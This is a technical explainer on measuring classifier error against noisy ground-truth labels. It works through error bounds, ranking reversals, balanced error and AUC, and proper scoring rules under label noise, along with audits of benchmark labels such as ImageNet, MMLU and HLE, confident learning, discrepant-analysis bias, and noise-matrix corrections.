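If the classifier's errors may depend on the labeller's, the true error rate can be anywhere from |m − ρ| to m + ρ (as long as m + ρ is at most 1), where m is the error rate measured against the noisy label and ρ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With m = 0.14 and ρ = 0.10, that range is 0.04 to 0.24. At 0.04, the classifier is right on every case with a wrong label, so all the label errors are counted as its errors. At 0.24, it repeats all the labeller's mistakes and is wrong on another 14% of cases. The estimate under independence is 0.05, so if independence fails, the true error rate can be at most 0.01 lower than estimated but up to 0.19 higher.

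*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) illustrates how label noise affects a comparison between classifiers. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could have a measured rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 1.0% could have a measured rate between 5% and 7%. The worse filter might well have the lower measured rate. A bigger test set does not narrow these ranges.

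### Does noise lower every score equally?

Label noise affects comparisons between classifiers even in the most favourable case, where the noise is uniform and independent, because better classifiers lose more measured accuracy. At noise rate ρ, a classifier with accuracy a loses ρ(2a − 1). With ρ = 0.10, an accuracy of 95% becomes 86%, one of 70% becomes 66%, and one of 50% doesn't change. The classifiers stay in the same order because every difference in accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ.

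Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the same shrinkage and examine what it implies for how to spend a labelling budget. They prove that, for picking the better of two classifiers with a large enough budget, it is better to collect one label each for more cases than to collect several labels per case and take a majority vote, as benchmark designers often do.

Three labellers who are each right 80% of the time show roughly why. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the expected difference between the classifiers 1.32 times as large as with one label. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many cases helps more, because it reduces the sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The theorem assumes that labels are the main expense, and it concerns only which classifier is better. Adding cases does not reduce the bias in each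 classifier's measured error.

Under class-conditional noise, the order itself can change. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the labeller misses 40% of true positives but never raises a false alarm, so ρ1 = 0.4 and ρ0 = 0. Classifier A misses 20% of true positives and raises no false alarms. Classifier B finds every true positive but flags 10% of true negatives. Within each class, their errors are independent of the labeller's. For 1,000 cases, the expected counts are:

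| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 500 true positives | 100 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 500 true negatives | 0 | 50 |
| True error rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Disagreements with the label on true positives | 220 | 200 |
| Disagreements with the label on true negatives | 0 | 50 |
| Measured error rate | 0.22 | 0.25 |

B makes half as many errors as A and gets the worse score. Of the 100 positives that A misses, 40 also carry the label 0, so those misses count as successes. Meanwhile, A correctly flags 160 positives that carry the label 0, and they count as errors. Writing the measured error in terms of each classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate, with π for the share of true 1s, makes the distortion explicit:

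m = πρ1 + (1 − π)ρ0 + π(1 − 2ρ1) · (miss rate) + (1 − π)(1 − 2ρ0) · (false-alarm rate)

The first two terms are the same for every classifier. Each miss adds 1 − 2ρ1 = 0.2 disagreements on average, and each false alarm adds 1. Scoring with 0-1 loss against these labels therefore unintentionally amounts to scoring against the truth with false alarms weighted five times as heavily as misses.

With the first Danish radiologist's flip rates, a missed cancer would add 0.31 disagreements and a needless recall 0.94. So a miss would count for about a third of a recall, when the evaluator might want it to count for twenty. For women with the densest tissue, where that reader's sensitivity was 44.4%, the weight on a miss is slightly below zero. If the classifier's errors were independent of the reader's, missing a cancer in this group would on average improve the classifier's score. (That sensitivity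 is a rough estimate, so the sign is uncertain.)

Dorner and Hardt give the exact condition for the better classifier to win in expectation. Only the cases on which the two classifiers differ affect the comparison. Let q_b be the accuracy of the labels where only the better classifier is right, and q_w their accuracy where only the worse one is right. The better classifier has the higher expected score if and only if

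(2q_b − 1) · P(only the better is right) > (2q_w − 1) · P(only the worse is right)

In the example, only B is right on the 10% of cases that are positives A misses, and 60% of the labels on those cases are correct. Only A is right on the 5% that are B's false alarms, where all the labels are correct. The left side is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 and the right side is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, so B loses by 0.03, as in the table.

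The condition always holds if q_b is at least q_w. Dorner and Hardt assume this and consider exceptions unusual. They argue that the cases a better classifier gets wrong tend to be difficult for annotators too, which lowers q_w. Their example of a possible exception is a classifier trained on part of the test set. But the reversal above requires only a labeller who overlooks positives and two classifiers that tend to make opposite kinds of error, which doesn't seem unusual in medical screening.

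### Copied mistakes and the supposed ceiling

A classifier can score better than a perfect one, whose measured error is ρ, by repeating only some of the labeller's mistakes. By the identity, m is below ρ whenever P(both wrong) is more than e/2, that is, whenever more than half of the classifier's errors are on mislabelled cases. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the classifier repeats half of those mistakes but makes no others. Its true accuracy and measured accuracy are both 95%, while a perfect classifier's measured accuracy is 90%.

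A classifier's measured accuracy can exceed the accuracy of the labels, although label accuracy is commonly treated as a ceiling. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) covers the task of deciding, at a pause in a Tamil phone call, whether the speaker has finished. An AI model that listens to audio supplied the labels, and Santhoshkumar estimates from 197 clips that a person had also judged that 97.1% of the labels are right. Santhoshkumar argues that a measured accuracy much above this would mean agreeing with the labeller's errors, so such a score would be suspicious.

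The best classifier in that study scored 86.13%, which Santhoshkumar takes to mean that label quality isn't yet what limits it. The bounds support this interpretation, because a measured error of 13.9% and a label error of 2.9% put the true error between 11.0% and 16.8%, even if the classifier learned the labeller's habits.

In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that the accuracy of the labels is a ceiling on any classifier's expected agreement with them. The proof assumes class-conditional noise and a diagonally dominant noise matrix, meaning that the largest entry in each row of T is on the diagonal. When the true class is i, a classifier that answers j agrees with the label with probability T_ij, whatever the features, so no answer does better than i. Averaged over all cases, agreement therefore cannot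 exceed Σ_i P(Y = i) T_ii, which is the accuracy of the labels.

The theorem doesn't contradict the example of copying, because copying requires noise that the theorem excludes. A classifier can learn the labeller's mistakes if they depend on x, but has nothing to learn them from if they are random within each class. A classifier can also exceed the ceiling if test labels leak, because it can then memorise even random mistakes. On a small test set, a good classifier may exceed the ceiling slightly by luck.

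Copying is a particular worry when the same process generates the training and test labels, as it did in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026). The paper describes Laya, a classifier that picks one of several options for a text message. As a check, a language model from a different family independently labelled the 1,065 test items and contradicted the test label on 37. Laya disagreed with the test label on 39.9% of these contested items and 12.2% of the others.

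The higher figure could mean that some contested labels are wrong and Laya is right, or that these items are hard. Either way, contested items account for only about 15 of Laya's 140 recorded errors, so most of those errors are probably real. But Laya also agreed with the test label on about 22 contested items. If the second labeller was right about any of these, Laya made the same mistake as the test label and was scored as correct. Comparing the labels also can't reveal mistakes shared by the test label, the second labeller and Laya.

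### Comparisons that survive

Chen and colleagues also show that accuracy against noisy labels can identify the best classifier. On the same assumptions, if a perfect classifier exists, its noisy accuracy reaches the ceiling, and any classifier whose noisy accuracy approaches the ceiling must approach perfection. They conclude that a noisy validation set (a set of cases for choosing between models) is reliable and that a small one is enough. With 1,000 labels, there is a 99% probability that accuracy on the whole noisy population is at most 0.048 below the observed accuracy.

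This result applies mainly to the top of the ranking. The noise in the example of A and B meets both assumptions, since 0.6 exceeds 0.4 and 1 exceeds 0, yet the ranking was still wrong. The paper's convergence bound shows how this can happen. The true error is at most the shortfall from the ceiling divided by the smallest gap between a diagonal entry of T and another entry in its row. Here the ceiling is 0.80 and the smallest gap is 0.2. A falls short by 0.02, so its true error can be as high as 0.10, which is its actual error. B falls short by 0.05, so its true error could be as high as 0.25, but it is only 0.05.

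It also matters whether a perfect classifier exists. Suppose η(x), the class probability at some x, is 0.7, and the flip rates are the same. The best answer is 1, with a conditional risk of 0.3. But the label is 1 with probability only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so a classifier gets a better score by answering 0. Against these labels, answering 1 scores better only when η(x) exceeds 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Selecting for noisy accuracy would favour a classifier that answers 1 too rarely, no matter how large the validation set is.

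Balanced error does better. It is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so each class counts equally however common it is. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that class-conditional noise can't change which of two classifiers has the lower balanced error. Let α be the share of cases labelled 1 that are truly 0, and β the share of cases labelled 0 that are truly 1. Write FNR for the true miss rate and FPR for the true false-alarm rate. Among the cases labelled 1, a share 1 − α are real positives, which the classifier misses at the rate FNR. The rest are real negatives, to which it answers 0 at the rate 1 − FPR. The same reasoning applies to the cases labelled 0, so the measured rates are

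measured FNR = (1 − α) · FNR + α · (1 − FPR)

measured FPR = (1 − β) · FPR + β · (1 − FNR)

Adding the two and dividing by 2 gives

measured balanced error = (1 − α − β) · (true balanced error) + (α + β)/2

α and β depend on the labeller and on how common the classes are, but not on the classifier. Every classifier's balanced error therefore goes through the same straight line, and the order survives as long as α + β is below 1. For A and B, α is 0 and β is 200/700, or 0.286. The measured balanced errors are 0.214 for A and 0.179 for B, so B now wins, as it should.

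The same line applies to AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one (ties count half). Suppose one case labelled 1 and one labelled 0 are drawn at random. With probability (1 − α)(1 − β) both labels are right, and the chance that the case labelled 1 scores higher is the true AUC. With probability αβ both labels are wrong, and that chance is 1 − AUC. Otherwise the two cases belong to the same true class, and the chance is one half. Averaging over these possibilities gives an expected AUC against the noisy labels of (1 − α − β) · AUC + (α + β)/2.

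The noise preserves the ranking of classifiers but can greatly change their scores, especially when one class is rare. Among the women whom the first Danish reader flagged, 80.5% had no cancer, so α = 0.805, while β is only 0.004. Against that reader's labels, a perfect classifier would have a balanced error of 40% and an AUC of 0.60. Differences between classifiers would shrink to less than a fifth of their true size, so detecting them would require a very large test set.

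Menon and colleagues also show that, among weighted sums of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, only balanced error and its multiples keep this straight-line relation under every noise process they consider. Ordinary accuracy keeps it in special cases, such as uniform noise. These results assume class-conditional noise. If label errors depend on x, two classifiers can have different effective flip rates on the cases where they differ, so their ranking on noisy labels may not match their ranking on true labels.

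### Log loss and Brier score

Evaluators who score probabilities usually choose log loss or the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Both are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gets the best expected score. But when the outcome is a noisy label, the probability in question is the label's:

P(Ỹ = 1 | x) = η(x)(1 − ρ1) + (1 − η(x))ρ0

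Take a case that is certainly positive, so η(x) = 1, with labels that are wrong 10% of the time. The label is 1 with probability 0.9. The expected Brier score against it is 0.9(1 − q)² + 0.1q². Its derivative is 2q − 1.8, so the best forecast is 0.9. Log loss has its minimum at the same place. A classifier that rightly forecasts 0.99 gets a worse expected score than one that forecasts 0.9:

| | Forecast 0.9 | Forecast 0.99 |
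|---|---|---|
| Log loss against the true class | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Expected log loss against the label | 0.325 | 0.470 |
| Brier score against the true class | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Expected Brier score against the label | 0.090 | 0.098 |

A correct forecast of exactly 1 has infinite expected log loss when scored against a noisy label. Log loss can therefore reverse the ranking of two classifiers even under uniform noise, where accuracy preserves it.

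*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) examines the same effect in training. It allows the error rate ρ(x) to vary with x, as long as a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes and the right label remains the most likely. With two classes, the noisy probability is (1 − 2ρ(x))η(x) + ρ(x), which is above one half exactly when η(x) is. A model that learns this probability perfectly still chooses the best class everywhere, but its probabilities are no longer calibrated with respect to the true class.

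In a demonstration on simulated data, a small neural network trained on labels with a 20% flip rate reached 98.4% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on clean labels. The network trained on noisy labels also gave clearly less certain probabilities. Log loss on test labels with the same noise would tend to favor this network, while log loss on clean test labels would favor the one trained on clean labels, unless its few errors were extremely confident.

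### An experiment with spam filters

Spam filtering was an early field in which classifiers became more accurate than the people labelling the data. Cormack and Kołcz used 80,476 emails from a public collection of messages from the company Enron. Each email had a careful label from the organisers of TREC, a series of text-retrieval evaluations, and two labels from members of the public on the web. The two public labels disagreed on 10% of messages, and each disagreed with the organisers' label on 6.9%. Cormack and Kołcz estimated the random error of the public labels at 5.2%.

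They trained 17 filters on one set of public labels, then measured their errors against the other set and against the organisers' labels. They also built a third reference by statistically combining the outputs of all the filters, because such a combination usually beats any single filter. Before each comparison, they adjusted every filter's threshold so that its two kinds of error were equally frequent.

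| Labels used for scoring | Best filter's error | Worst filter's error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 6.76% | 9.71% |
| TREC organisers | 1.82% | 5.99% |
| Combined filters | 0.85% | 5.37% |

The best filter's measured error thus varied by a factor of eight, depending on the labels. The ranking changed much less. Some filters with similar error rates swapped places, but no reversal was statistically significant. Comparing two filters directly on only the messages where they disagreed worked well even with the public labels, and found a significant difference for 88% of the pairs.

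The gap between the best and worst filters shrank from 4.52 points in the bottom row to 2.95 in the top row. If errors were independent, a label error of 5.2% would have reduced it only to about 4.05. The worst filter may have shared more of the public's mistakes. It used the same algorithm as the best one, but its setting made it fit its training labels much more closely, and those labels came from the same public.

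The 0.85% may be too low. Measured error can't exceed e + ρ, so a measured error of 6.76% and a label error of 5.2% imply a true error of at least 1.56%. The adjusted thresholds could explain some of the discrepancy, and the public labels may have been wrong more often than 5.2%. But the combined labels could also understate the errors of the filters that produced them. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge this risk of "group think", since all the filters relied on the text of the messages.

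The ranking of filters was less stable by AUC than by error rate. Against the combined labels, the best filter also had the best AUC, with 0.041% of the area above the curve, compared with 0.051% for the runner-up. Against the organisers' labels and against the public labels, seven other filters had a better AUC. Class-conditional noise can change the AUC ranking only by chance, and the differences here were too large for that. Either the label errors depended on message content, as they would if people confuse particular kinds of mail, or the combined labels make this filter look better than it is.

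## How many test labels are wrong, and what relabelling does to scores

The formulas for measured error require a known share of wrong labels, ρ. Finding ρ requires rechecking labels against a better source. Rechecking a whole test set is expensive, so most auditors recheck only some labels, and which labels they choose affects both how many errors they find and the scores they compute afterwards.

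### Ten common test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspect labels and suggested an alternative for each. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at each flagged example and chose the recorded label, the suggestion, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it alone. Seven of the ten sets show the range:

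| Test set | Labels flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes) | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
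| QuickDraw (doodles) | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |

The average over all ten was 3.3%. That is a lower bound, because the workers checked only flagged labels. For ImageNet, experts later reviewed 1,000 unflagged images, one from each class, and judged 16% of their labels wrong. The algorithm had left 89% of the images unflagged, so these errors add about 14 percentage points, and Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller concluded that the true share was closer to 20% than to 6%.

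Most of the extra errors weren't plain mistakes, though. The experts saw both the recorded class and another one in 9.1% of the unflagged images, saw neither in 3.7%, and preferred a single other class in only 3.2%. Whether "sofa" is a wrong label for a photo of a dog on a sofa is partly a matter of definition.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers. But the ranking almost reversed on the 1,428 images where most workers preferred the algorithm's suggestion. When the corrected labels replaced the recorded ones on those images, the large network NASNet fell from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share of such images rose from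 2.9% to 9%.

The image selection may exaggerate this reversal. The selection algorithm used a ResNet-50's predictions, so an image was more likely to be selected if that kind of network classified it correctly and its label was wrong. Networks of the same family would then score well on the selected images.

### How confident learning finds suspect labels

The algorithm was confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed in *Confident Learning* to clean training data. Its only inputs are the recorded labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities.

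1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train on three and predict the fourth, then rotate, so that no label influences the prediction for its own example.
2. For each class, average the probability the classifier gives that class over the examples labelled with it. This is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out of the count.
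4. Count the examples for each pair of recorded label and likely true class, and scale the counts so that they add up to the real number of examples with each label. The share of examples in pairs that don't match is the estimate of ρ.
5. Rank all examples by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the best alternative, and flag as many from the top as the estimate implies.

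Suppose images labelled "dog" get an average probability of 0.8 for dog, and images labelled "fox" get an average of 0.6 for fox. The algorithm uses these averages as thresholds. An image labelled "fox" that gets 0.85 for dog counts as a likely dog. One that gets 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for fox counts as neither, even though dog is the classifier's first choice, because both probabilities are below their thresholds. If 60 of 100 images labelled "fox" count as likely foxes and 15 as likely dogs, the algorithm estimates that 15/75 of all 100 images, or 20, are really dogs.

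The separate thresholds compensate for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the count finds all the wrong labels and no others under three main conditions. The noise must be class-conditional, each label must be more likely on examples of its own class than on examples of any other, and errors in the predicted probabilities must never move a class's probability across that class's threshold. The last condition is hard to meet, because it rules out a classifier that gets the same images wrong as the labeller.

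### What detection misses

Confident learning can miss a wrong label if the classifier makes the same mistake as the labeller, because the classifier then gives that label a high probability. It can also flag a correct label on an unusual image, as it did with a photo taken from inside a cockpit and correctly labelled "airplane". On CIFAR-10, the workers confirmed only 54 of the 275 flags, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on that dataset between the errors people recognised and the ones confident learning identified.

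Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a network's ordinary output probabilities measure its uncertainty badly. They detected more synthetic label errors by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. But Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that no method is best in every setting, since the results depend on the kind of noise, the number of classes, the network and how long it trains.

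Estimating how many labels are wrong is a different task from finding them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, state the relation between the two. Let precision be the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall the share of wrong labels that the method flags. Then

share flagged = ρ · recall / precision

because both sides, multiplied by precision, give the share of labels that are wrong and flagged. The experiments concern training labels, but the identity holds for any set.

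Their results for confident learning on Food-101N, a set of food photos with labels from the web, show that a method can estimate the number of wrong labels well but still miss most of them. Confident learning flagged 19.8% of the labels, close to the true error rate of 19.2%. But only 46% of the flagged labels were wrong, so it found fewer than half of the errors, and false alarms brought the total close to the true count.

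The method that Li, Fan and colleagues propose has the opposite weakness, as it often flags well under the true number of wrong labels. It is for a network that has already memorised its wrong labels, so that its predictions no longer contradict them. For each example, it computes which parameters would change most with further training on the recorded label, and compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It then repeats the calculation with the nearest other class as the label, and flags the example if that label fits better. In 11 settings with label noise, 94% of the flagged labels were wrong on average, compared with 85% for confident learning. With human labels for CIFAR-100, of which 41.3% were wrong, the method flagged only 19.2% of the labels.

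The method mostly missed errors between similar classes. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups, such as kinds of tree. The method found 28% of the errors when the wrong label came from the same group as the true class, and 54% when it came from another group. A low error count from such a method therefore doesn't show that the labels are good. A classifier is also most likely to repeat the labeller's mistakes between similar classes.

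### Audits of language-model benchmarks

Tests for language models usually consist of questions with an answer key, which serves as the labels. A question can also be faulty, for instance because it refers to a missing equation.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) audited MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Fourteen experts rechecked 100 random questions from each subject. Weighted by subject size, the results give an estimate that 6.49% of all questions are faulty, including unclear questions and those with no right answer or several. In virology the figure was 57%. Models' answers played no part in choosing the questions, so 6.49% is a fair estimate for the whole test, apart from any mistakes the experts made.

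The changes in ranking that Gema and colleagues report are less convincing. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first when they dropped the faulty questions. But only about 43 questions were left, so each answer was worth 2.3 percentage points, and a single answer separated first place from fifth. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Dropping questions could lower the score that much only if they dropped more than four-fifths of them, so the cause was probably something else, perhaps an error in reading the model's answers.

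In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several language models and inspected every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. In a random sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one, so 9% were faulty. Leading models at the time had an error rate of only about 5% on GSM8K, so they must have matched the answer key on many of the faulty questions, for example by reading an ambiguous question the same way as its writer.

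Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their count is a lower bound, because they did not check questions where every model agreed with the key. The cleaned tests still showed that, on most tasks, every model made some real mistakes, which people had tended to dismiss as label noise.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, has had a more thorough check. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts review every question, with eight attempts by each of several AI models as extra evidence. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of wrong answers is lower than these numbers suggest, because some revisions only affect the written explanation, which scoring ignores. The scores on text-only questions rose considerably:

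| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The order of the models stayed the same on the full set of questions. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first, and DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook Grok 4.1 Fast. Oddly, every model now does better on the changed questions than on the test as a whole. The uncertain questions could explain this, since they may still have wrong answers in the key, which would lower the overall score. The models' attempts may also have influenced which questions the experts revised and how, which would bias the new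 key towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues say model outputs never replaced the experts' judgement, but the experts did see those outputs.

### Tests made from what models get wrong

When models do too well on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the examples the models still fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how many wrong labels end up in the harder test. Two groups have independently relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. 11.1% of the original labels name something that isn't in the picture, according to the 2026 relabelling, which marked every noticeable object. 15.7% are wrong according to the earlier one. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

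Guo ran 66 classifiers on these images, and all 66 were marked wrong on 1,892 of them. Among those with a definite new annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind of hard case a benchmark builder wants.

ImageNet-Hard, a published test of this kind, has the same problem. Of its images from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring against the new annotations changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2) and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. In ImageNet-A, where people selected clear images from those that models had misclassified, about 10% of labels were wrong, which is no worse than in ImageNet itself.

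### Labels for safety classifiers

Labels that mark content as safe or harmful have been audited in similar ways. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) describes a model trained on image–caption pairs with automatic safety labels. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, drawn equally from the four combinations of safe and unsafe caption and image. The automatic labels matched the majority judgement on 86% of captions and 81% of images. For *ATBench* (2026), a test of whether classifiers can recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents, five reviewers rechecked all 1,000 records before release and changed only a few of the safe/unsafe labels.

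In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) describe a safety classifier in which language models debate whether a text breaks a written policy. They report that it found some label noise in existing safety benchmarks, and suggest using it to audit datasets and help human labellers.

If people recheck only the labels that a classifier contradicts, the audit can raise its score but not lower it. Each flipped label turns a recorded error into a success. Some of the labels the classifier agrees with may also be wrong, but nobody rechecks them.

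### Why rechecking only disagreements inflates the score

Suppose a two-class test has 1,000 cases. The label is wrong on 100 of them and classifier A is wrong on 50. A learned from labels made by the same people who labelled the test, so 30 of its errors are on mislabelled cases. A disagrees with the label on the 70 cases where only the label is wrong and the 20 where only A is wrong, so its measured accuracy is 91%.

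An auditor now rechecks those 90 disagreements without making mistakes, correcting 70 labels and confirming 20 errors by A. A's measured accuracy rises to 98%, although its true accuracy is 95%, because the 30 errors it shares with the labeller still count as successes. For the same reason, the estimated share of wrong labels is 7% instead of 10%. In general, this procedure gives an error rate of e − P(both wrong), so it never overstates the classifier's error. If A's errors had been independent of the labeller's, only 5 would have been shared, and the corrected accuracy would have been 95.5%.

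The corrected labels are also unfair to other classifiers. Let classifier B have the same true accuracy as A, but with errors that are independent of both A's and the labeller's:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy against the original labels | 91% | 86% |
| Accuracy after rechecking A's disagreements | 98% | 92.3% |

B is right on nearly all of the 30 cases whose labels are still wrong, and each of those right answers is scored as an error. The gap between the two classifiers' scores has therefore grown from 5 points to 5.7, even though they are equally good.

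In diagnostic testing this procedure is called discrepant analysis. Researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and send the samples on which they disagree to a third, better test. The third result replaces the older test's result for those samples, and the other samples keep their original results. Reference results can therefore change only where the new test disagrees with them, so every change raises the new test's measured accuracy. This would happen even if the third test were a coin toss. In the example above, tossing a coin for each of the 90 disagreements would raise A's measured accuracy from 91% to about 95.5%.

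Guo's figures give a rough estimate of how large the bias could be for ImageNet. A ResNet-50 disagrees with the recorded label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels are wrong, so it disagrees with a wrong label on about 7% of all images. Since 11.1% of all labels are wrong, it must agree with a wrong label on about 4% of images. An auditor who rechecked only the disagreements would miss more than a third of the wrong labels and overstate the network's accuracy by about four points (somewhat less after dropping photos that show none of the 1,000 classes).

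Rechecking every image where any of several models disagrees with the label, as Vendrow and colleagues did, catches far more wrong labels than rechecking only the images where all the models disagree with it. Only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels are on images where all 66 of Guo's classifiers disagreed with the label.

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well. The true error rate is

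e = P(disagree) · (share of disagreements where the classifier is wrong) + P(agree) · (share of agreements where the label is wrong)

and the second term is the one that selective rechecking sets to zero. In the example, A and the original label agree on 910 cases, of which 30, or 3.3%, are wrong. If the auditor rechecks 200 of these at random, six or seven should turn out to be wrong. The estimated error rate is then 2% + 0.91 × 3.3% = 5%, with a standard error of about one point. If none of the 200 were wrong, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of the agreements are.

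It also helps if the people rechecking don't know what the classifier answered. In the 2021 audit, neither the Mechanical Turk workers nor the experts who reviewed some of the same flagged images knew which of the labels they saw was the algorithm's suggestion. The workers chose the suggestion alone for 24.7% of the images both groups reviewed, and the experts for 17.7%. The experts spent about 13 times as long on each image and more often decided that neither label was right.

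## Correcting a score when the label error rates are known or sampled

An evaluator can recheck a random sample of labels to estimate how often the labeller gets each class wrong, then use these error rates to correct a score for the whole test set without relabelling it. The rates usually come from trusted labels, but they can sometimes be estimated without them if several annotators label each case.

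### Inverting the noise matrix

Suppose the noise is class-conditional, so one noise matrix T applies to every case. Let C be the table that gives the share of cases with each combination of prediction and true class, and let C̃ be the same table with recorded labels in place of true classes. A case whose true class is k gets the label j with probability T_kj, whatever the prediction was. Each row of C̃ is therefore the matching row of C multiplied by T:

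C̃ = C · T,  so  C = C̃ · T⁻¹

With two classes, T has an inverse whenever J isn't zero.

Take classifier A from the earlier ranking example, where the two classes were equally common, ρ1 was 0.4 and ρ0 was 0. The evaluator observes the two "recorded" columns below, and inversion recovers the two "true" columns:

| | Recorded 1 | Recorded 0 | True 1 | True 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |
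| Predicted 0 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

We can recover the true class proportions from these numbers by hand. The labeller gives the label 1 to 60% of truly positive cases and to no others, so the 0.24 in the first row comes from a truly positive share of 0.24/0.6 = 0.40. The other 0.16 of that share carries the label 0 and fills the next column, so the row contains no truly negative cases. In the second row, the truly positive share is 0.06/0.6 = 0.10, of which 0.04 is mislabelled. Subtracting that 0.04 from 0.54 leaves a truly negative share of 0.50.

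The cells where prediction and class differ add up to 0.22 before the correction and to A's true error rate, 0.10, after it. The same correction lowers classifier B's error rate from 0.25 to 0.05, so B now has the lower error rate. Sensitivity, precision and F1 depend only on this table, so the evaluator can also compute them from the corrected table.

Inversion magnifies sampling error. In a test set of 100 cases, the first row might contain 26 and 14 cases instead of the expected 24 and 16. Inversion would then give 43.3 truly positive cases and −3.3 truly negative ones. A mistake in T biases the result however large the test set is. For example, an evaluator who took ρ1 to be 0.3 when it was 0.4 would estimate A's error rate as 0.143.

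The method also fails if the classifier and the labeller share mistakes, because the label then depends on more than the true class. In the extreme case, a classifier that copies this labeller exactly also misses 40% of true positives. Its true error rate is 20%, but inversion gives −20%. On a large test set, an impossible value means the assumed noise is wrong. Milder copying is more dangerous because it produces a plausible error rate that is too low.

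### A corrected loss for each case

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, build the same correction into the loss itself. They assume class-conditional noise with known flip rates and replace L with a corrected loss L̃, which takes the recorded label instead of the true class:

L̃(1, a) = [(1 − ρ0) · L(1, a) − ρ1 · L(0, a)] / J

L̃(0, a) = [(1 − ρ1) · L(0, a) − ρ0 · L(1, a)] / J

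For either true class, the average of L̃ over the labels the case might receive equals the true loss. With 0-1 loss and both flip rates at 0.1, an answer that matches the label scores −0.1/0.8 = −0.125, and one that doesn't match scores 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. A right answer matches the label 90% of the time, so its average is 0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 1.125 = 0. A wrong answer matches 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × (−0.125) + 0.9 × 1.125 = 1.

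For the classifier with a measured error of 0.14, the average corrected loss over the whole test set is 0.86 × (−0.125) + 0.14 × 1.125 = 0.05, which equals its true error.

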